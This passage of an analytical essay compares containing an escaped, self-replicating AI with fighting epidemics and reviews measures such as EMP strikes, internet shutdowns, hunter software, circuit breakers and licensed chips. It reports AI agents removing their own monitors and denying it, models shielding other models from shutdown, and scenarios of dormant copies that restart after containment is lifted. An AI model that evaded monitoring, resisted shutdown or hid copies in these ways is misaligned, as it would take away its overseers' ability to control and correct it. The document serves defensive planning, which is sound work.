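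The first case fits over-persistence well. The second fits less well because, although removing the monitor may have helped the agent complete its task, denying the removal afterwards did not. No public evidence shows that either agent was trying to avoid shutdown. But OpenAI's rule that staff must pause dangerous activity within 30 minutes depends on an alert reaching them, so an agent can defeat the rule by accident, and emergency planners have to prepare for accidental as well as deliberate interference.

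### Six ways to become hard to unplug

An AI system can be hard to switch off even if it never resists. Sourbut's essay *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that make a system "un-unpluggable", and he expects a system with enough of any one of them to be very hard to shut down. Pathogens also have several of these properties.

| Property | In a pathogen | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
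| Speed | COVID-19 reached most countries within months | Agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours |
| Going unnoticed | People spread it before they feel ill | Copies lie dormant, or nobody recognises a harmful aim |
| Redundancy | It survives in many hosts at once | Copies run on machines in several countries |
| Dependence | Almost nobody needs it | Businesses and individuals rely on it |
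| Defence | Chance mutations evade drugs and immunity | It could use hacking, propaganda or legal protection |
| Expansion | It multiplies until it runs short of hosts | It copies itself, or people copy it |

Sourbut thought that the AI systems of the time could not make backup copies of themselves. Palisade's replication experiment has since shown that models can do this on poorly protected machines.

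The largest difference between an AI system and a pathogen is that people can come to depend on the AI system. If a hospital relies on one, shutting it down harms patients, and the hospital's managers have reason to oppose the shutdown. Sourbut expected the first serious difficulties to come from this kind of collateral damage. Developers could reduce the damage by requiring important customers to keep a working alternative, but an alternative costs money every year and most customers would never need it.

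### What an escaped AI would still need

An AI adversary that can plan also has a weakness that a virus lacks. A virus uses its host's cells to copy itself, while an AI needs chips and electricity, nearly all of which people own. Planning cannot free the AI from this dependence unless it can deceive, pay or overpower the owners.

Copies might also work against each other, since they may have different instructions and notes and compete for the same servers. The evidence so far is not very reassuring, though. OpenAI's agents cooperated in July although each was meant to work alone. Fortune (2026) describes research from the University of California in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human behaviour or be generally averse to harming other agents. When agents in *SurvAIval* resisted shutting down a related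 agent, they directly intervened in 70 per cent of cases.

An agent with goals can also respond to threats and offers, which a virus cannot. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI that cares only about making paperclips and needs zinc for them. It would rather steal zinc than buy it, but it buys if it expects to be punished for stealing. But the AI knows that people will carry out the threat only if punishing it would harm them less than letting the theft pass.

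That condition is hard to meet when the remedy does a lot of damage. If a copy steals $1 million worth of processor time a month and the only way to punish it is a blackout that costs $1 billion, the threat of a blackout is not credible. Cancelling one customer's account costs a hosting company little, so a company that threatens to cancel an account will probably do it.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that deterrence would work against an AI that can replicate and secure its own compute or energy, because sanctions and even force might lose their effect. The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because an AI that still rents its servers has something to lose, while one with its own power supply and many hidden copies may have very little.

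Bargaining also depends on whether the copies can coordinate, because otherwise a deal with one does not bind the others. A deal with copies that can coordinate might hold, but they would be harder to remove by force.

An AI might also have no reason to resist. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) proves that an agent whose goals fully match human interests loses by resisting shutdown. This is close to true by definition. The proof would not cover an agent that escaped because its goals were slightly wrong.

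### People who will not cooperate

People resist remedies too, often for understandable reasons. Mary Mallon, a cook in New York, carried typhoid bacteria but felt well and did not believe she was infecting anyone. Health officials isolated her in 1907 and released her in 1910 after she promised to stop cooking. Cooking paid better than her other work, and she went back to it under a false name. In 1915 she infected 25 people at a maternity hospital, two of whom died, and officials isolated her for the rest of her life.

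Health workers have to reach more people when some refuse to quarantine. In the earlier outbreak with an R of 1.65, tracers had to quarantine about 40 per cent of newly infected people in time. If a fifth of the people they reached refused to stay at home, the tracers would have to reach about 50 per cent. Paying people's wages during quarantine may therefore do as much good as hiring more tracers.

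People might shelter an AI system because it earns them money, because they are attached to it, or because they believe that switching it off would harm it. Sourbut thinks concern for the welfare of present systems is probably misplaced, though he admits that nobody knows. He expects emotional dependence to create perhaps as much pressure against shutdown as economic dependence. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had grown fond of it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

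Those users could only complain, because OpenAI had the weights. If the weights had escaped, some users could have kept running the model themselves. Most people who refuse quarantine stop being infectious within weeks, whereas a person who keeps the weights can pass them on for years to others who want them.

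## Emergency measures against a widely spread AI

If copies of a model run in many countries and some of the people hosting them refuse to switch them off, responders cannot end the escape by shutting down machines one at a time. They can still target what all the copies need, such as electricity, networks and processors. People need these things too, so the measures in this section would do far more damage than a quarantine or a patch. No government has used any of them against an AI, and the evidence on how they would work comes from engineering estimates, exercises and plans.

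*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, a US research organisation, examines three such measures. It assumes that an AI is spreading around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe, and it considers only measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. This excludes local steps, such as cutting the power to one data centre, and anything that needs long negotiations with other countries.

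### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon could be exploded at the edge of space to try to destroy the hardware that the AI's copies run on. The explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which produces high voltages in wires and other conductors on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, or 500 volts across a conductor one centimetre long. That could destroy small components connected to the conductor, and longer wires pick up more energy.

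However, buildings offer a good deal of protection. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field tenfold, which would leave 50 volts across the same centimetre. Large data centres may well have such shielding. Many devices also have built-in protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks the only way to find out how much damage a pulse would do is to set one off.

It would also take many weapons. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three quarters of its maximum over only about 100,000 of that. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would have to recover between explosions, which would take an unknown amount of time.

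The pulse might work better against power lines than against servers. Knocking out the lines would stop the AI's processors once backup power ran out, but it would also leave people without electricity, perhaps for a long time. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might respond with their own weapons. If the authorities knew where the copies were, they could cut the power to those places instead; otherwise they would have to black out almost everywhere. It is hard to think of a situation between these two in which the pulse would be the best choice, and Vermeer doubts that it is viable at all.

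### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would make it harder for copies to reach new machines and work together. The internet has no main switch, but Vermeer considers three places where someone might interrupt it.

The first measure would disrupt internet routing. The internet consists of many separately run networks, which continually exchange lists of the addresses they can reach. A few very large networks, called Tier 1 providers, connect the rest. If all of these withdrew their lists at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need control of almost all the Tier 1 providers at the same time, and most of them are probably based abroad. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.

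The domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numeric addresses that computers use, is an easier target. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If these organisations shut down the root servers, most look-ups would still work for about a day because other servers store recent answers. The greater problem is that people need the names but a program can work from a stored list of numeric addresses, so a shutdown might stop the responders and not the AI.

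Governments could also cut physical connections. There are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling all of them is not feasible, but disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The remaining traffic could still travel over private links and satellites.

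Even a partial shutdown would make copying large models much slower. If it cut a one-gigabit connection to a hundredth of its speed, a 5,000-gigabyte model would take 46 days to transfer instead of 11 hours. But Qwen3.5-122B, the model in Palisade's replication experiment, would still take only about 26 hours, and the short messages that copies might use to coordinate would hardly slow down.

Shutting down the internet would cause enormous harm, because banks, emergency services, traffic control and the control systems of power and water companies all use it. A shutdown would also only contain the AI, so responders would still have to remove the copies and organise that work without the internet.

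### Software that hunts the AI

Vermeer's third measure is to release software that spreads in the same way as the AI. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and keep their processors busy with useless calculations. This resembles vaccination, because an occupied machine cannot host a copy of the AI. At an R0 of 3, the vermin would have to fill two thirds of the suitable processors before the AI's copies started to die out, and the owners could not use those processors either.

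The other version, hunter/killer AI, would look for copies of the escaped model and delete them. It would have a clear advantage in computing power, because it could use whole data centres while the escaped AI would have to gather processors from machines it had broken into. But a hunter that could beat a capable, adaptable opponent might need just as much independence, and its makers might then lose control of it too. They could build in an off switch, but the escaped AI might find and use it.

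There is a small precedent for using one self-spreading program to remove another. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed the Blaster worm from Windows computers and installed Microsoft's patch. It searched for new machines so aggressively that it clogged networks, though its maker had programmed it to delete itself in 2004. A capable AI would be harder to remove because, unlike Blaster, it could resist.

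Vermeer thinks software is more likely to work than the other two measures, though he calls it highly speculative. He suggests using it first, then an internet shutdown, and a pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because a shutdown would also cut the software off from machines it had not yet searched. He thinks none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable. He expects fast local measures, taken by countries that had planned together, to do more good and less harm than global measures taken by one country alone. This is plausible, but his paper did not examine the local measures.

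### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper for RAND, focuses more on who should take which measure and when. His May 2026 framework separates accidents from adversaries, which are AIs that deliberately work against human control. In an accident, AI systems interact too fast for people to keep up, as trading programs do in a stock market crash, or people come to depend on AI so much that they can no longer switch it off.

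He recommends circuit breakers for accidents. They should act automatically, separate the systems from each other, be easy to reset, and leave the systems disconnected if they fail. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves the safe range. He recommends increasingly severe steps against an adversary. Each step needs approval from a higher level of government and stays in force until the authorities have verified that the threat is gone.

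He divides both kinds of measure into three classes, according to how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Against an accident | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre | Automatic kill switches; steps that need a person's approval | Closer monitoring; isolation of particular systems |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; splitting up national networks | Network shutdowns; cutting off compute; coordination between countries |
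| 2: emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries | Shutting down power and production |

OpenAI's response to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits Class 0 because the company could stop the agents on its own computers. If a model's weights escaped, the incident could quickly move from Class 0 to Class 1. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a capable AI has escaped but still depends on a few identifiable computers. Cutting off those computers during that window may be enough.

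Circuit breakers are highly practical because companies and regulators could install them now, without first agreeing on how likely a hostile AI is. The framework's main weakness is that responders have to know which kind of incident they are facing. When two of OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring in October, even the company could not say for certain why. An automatic reset after what looks like an accident would be a serious mistake if the AI was an adversary. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his paper leaves out detection, says little about how to tell an accident from an adversary, and does not discuss how countries would coordinate.

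Gruetzemacher is more convincing when he insists that responders must neutralise the threat before they lift containment. The obvious danger is dormant copies. In his scenario, the AI could leave behind a small program before containment that reads news reports. When the reports indicated that governments were relaxing their measures, the program would reassemble the weights from the devices where the AI had hidden them and restart the model. To reduce this risk, he suggests that data centres restart in a restricted safe mode until checks are complete.

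### When a measure is worth its damage

Gruetzemacher proposes, as a rule of thumb, that the authorities move up to the next class of measures once the incident has done roughly as much damage as those measures would.

The rule keeps the total damage within twice the lowest possible amount. Computer scientists call a similar problem ski rental. A skier who doesn't know how long the season will last can rent skis by the day or buy a pair. If she rents until she has spent the price of a pair and then buys, she never pays more than twice what she would have paid with perfect foresight. Suppose a shutdown does $1 billion of damage. If the incident ends by itself after $300 million, the authorities were right to wait. If it reaches $1 billion and they then act, the total is $2 billion, twice the damage of acting on the first day.

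This guarantee holds only if the shutdown works completely and at once. Suppose that the damage so far doubles every T days and that the authorities need L days to agree and act. If the shutdown does damage C, the total is

C × (1 + 2^(L/T))

With a doubling time of one day and a delay of three days, the total is nine times C. The authorities would have to start well below the threshold to make up for the delay.

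The rule fails altogether against an AI that does no visible harm until it is ready, because the damage stays at zero until it is too late. Gruetzemacher partly avoids this problem. For Class 2 he compares the cost of the shutdown with the threat and not with the damage so far, and he reserves such measures for cases where people are about to lose control permanently. It would be better to look ahead in every class. If an incident would do damage H with probability p, and a measure that does damage C would prevent a share s of it, the measure is worth taking when

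p × s × H > C

Suppose an escaped AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and a shutdown would prevent 80 per cent of it. The expected benefit is $4 billion, so a shutdown that costs $1 billion is worthwhile even before any damage has occurred. If the chance is only 0.5 per cent, the expected benefit falls to $400 million and the shutdown is no longer worthwhile. Nobody knows how to estimate this chance to within a factor of ten. Gruetzemacher's rule at least relies on something officials can observe, which may be why he chose it.

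Reducing C helps under either rule. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare food supplies, medicines and backup power for a shutdown. Officials are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know people will survive it, and the threat of one is also more credible to an AI that can be deterred.

### The comparison with lockdowns

Epidemic lockdowns give some idea of what it costs to interrupt normal life to stop transmission. The International Monetary Fund estimated that the world economy shrank by about 3 per cent in 2020, or roughly $2.6 trillion. Only part of this was due to lockdowns. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone data to compare neighbouring areas of the United States under different rules. Visits to businesses had fallen by 60 percentage points, but legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points, so most people who stayed at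 home would have done so anyway.

An internet shutdown would leave people no such choice, and the losses could mount faster. If it stopped a third of the world's output (an invented figure), the losses after 33 days would equal those of the whole 2020 slump. A power cut would do even more damage.

During the lockdowns of 2020, hospitals still had electricity, health officials could telephone each other, and many people worked from home over the internet. Scientists shared data on the virus and developed vaccines. Shutting down networks to contain an AI would take away many of the tools that responders need, including the usual way of delivering patches. A power cut would also stop the computers they use to search for copies of the AI.

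Waiting also achieves less against a copied AI than against an epidemic. A long lockdown ends many infections without anyone having to find them, but a copy on a disconnected computer is unchanged when the network comes back. Shutting down the network only gives responders time to find the copies, and it makes the search harder.

### The Robot Insurgency exercises

Officials would have to weigh all this quickly, perhaps without knowing what they were dealing with. RAND tested how they might cope by running a two-hour exercise four times, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, in which participants played the president's most senior national security advisers. In the first half, they faced an attack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems in the United States. Twenty-six people had died in Los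 Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

The players' main difficulty in the first half was working out who or what was behind the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was an AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. They could not prepare to fight China and ask for its help at the same time. But they found some steps that made sense in every case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

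The delay in the exercise was realistic. In July 2026, nine days passed after the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers before OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible, even though both companies were investigating. The organisers of the exercise told the players what was responsible, but a real government might have to act without knowing.

Even when the players knew the answer, they struggled to plan a response. They wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could do so, and they had no list of what to unplug first. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to organise a response. Some thought the public should destroy dangerous devices, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Their ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating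 a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

Four short exercises are not enough to predict what a government would do. Of the 50 participants, 33 were researchers rather than current or former officials, and RAND had written a scenario in which the AI had already spread almost everywhere. The exercises are more useful for identifying what was missing. Players in every run wanted ways to shut down particular systems, backups for critical infrastructure, and a channel to China set up before the crisis, none of which governments can create in a week.

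### Chips that need a licence to run

The most ambitious measure to prepare beforehand is a processor that stops working unless someone regularly renews its permission to run. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the US think tank the Center for a New American Security, describes how this could work. Each data-centre chip would contain a security module, a protected circuit that checks for a valid licence key. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue and renew the key, and the module would block the chip when the key expired.

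If licences lasted a week, a regulator could stop every licensed chip in the world within a week by not renewing the licences, without having to find the chips or get anyone's cooperation. Phones and data-centre chips already contain many of the parts needed to enforce such licences. Apple, for example, uses similar circuits to keep unauthorised programs off the iPhone.

But the licence covers the chip, not the model running on it, so an escaped copy that hijacks a legitimate company's server runs on a chip with a valid licence. The regulator then has to work out which chips host copies, or refuse to renew any licences and stop the defenders' AI along with the attacker's. Licences would work best against copies on stolen or smuggled chips, whose keys the regulator could cancel with little harm to anyone else.

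The owner of a chip can also try to disable the module. CNAS warns that manufacturers generally don't design today's versions to withstand a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip. A reasonable first step would be to combine inspections with chips that show visible traces of tampering. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate protection. Old chips would remain in use after that. If the total number of chips stayed the same and a quarter of the remaining old ones went out of service each year, licences would cover two thirds of chips after about four years, the share needed to stop copies with an R0 of 3, provided that none of them could run on licensed chips. Some copies would not need data-centre chips, since smaller models can run on consumer hardware.

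The power to switch off the world's AI chips would also attract attackers. Anyone who stole the signing keys could license their own chips or stop everyone else's. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a similar concern about a much milder proposal that would only track chips' locations.

That milder proposal is the closest thing to a chip licence now before the US Congress. The Chip Security Act, which is meant to prevent the smuggling of advanced chips to China, would require exporters to be able to verify where their chips are. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch. But the bill would order a study of further mechanisms, which might include one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*,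 reports that in mid-November lawmakers were still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the government up to a year to introduce the requirement.

Even location checks have met resistance. The chip industry's US association called them "potentially infeasible" in March. But a congressman who supports the bill says staff from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia publicly opposes kill switches, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports, and worries that foreign customers would stop trusting its products. In September, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before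 disaster strikes* still described the chip licence as a proposal. Nothing in Congress would change that soon, so it would be unwise to count on licences if an AI escapes in the next few years.

### Limits that bind a superintelligence

All of these preparations may help only if some defences hold against even a highly intelligent AI. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that some would, because even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, has to obey the laws of physics and mathematics. Security engineers can build on those limits. They aim for layers of defence that take the AI time and effort to get through and make it more likely that someone notices, rather than for perfect protection.

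Their example is a secret message from Alice to Bob that an AI tries to read. As the AI becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment against stray radio signals and switch to newer codes. Their last resort is a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message. If the message is a string of ones and zeros, m, and the key is k, Alice sends

c = m ⊕ k

where ⊕ means that she flips each digit of m wherever k has a one. Every message of that length would produce the same c under some key, and all keys are equally likely. An AI that intercepts c therefore learns nothing except the length, however much computing power it has. But Alice and Bob have to exchange the key safely beforehand and can use it only once.

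Most of the cryptography that protects the internet has no such proof and relies instead on calculations that nobody knows how to do quickly. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography that had been in the mathematics all along. The newer standards designed to resist quantum computers are not affected. Still, unlike the one-time pad, a defence that depends on a calculation being too hard may fail without warning, and a chip licence would be a defence of this type.

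*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects that many of the recommended safeguards have already failed against human attackers. The Stuxnet worm reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection, and someone who can manipulate staff does not need to break a code. The essay adds that careful security reviews could take years, which would be too slow if an AI's abilities grew quickly, and that almost everything an AI could turn into a weapon would need protection.

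The first objection is fair, but it is mainly about people rather than physical limits. Stuxnet needed someone to carry an infected drive inside. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that an attacker could get in through staff, and would require several people to approve anything important. If an AI could persuade each of three keyholders one time in ten, it would persuade all three one time in 1,000, and it would almost always alert at least one who refused. The essay finds this part of the argument more convincing. But the calculation holds only if the three decide independently. If one forged order from their superior would convince all of them, the second and third keyholders add no protection.

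The objection about scale is harder to answer. A government could install the manual switches that Gruetzemacher recommends, with several keyholders for each, at a few hundred power stations, but not on every computer that might host a copy. Physical limits can therefore help people remain able to order a shutdown, but they do little to reduce the harm it causes or to find the copies afterwards.
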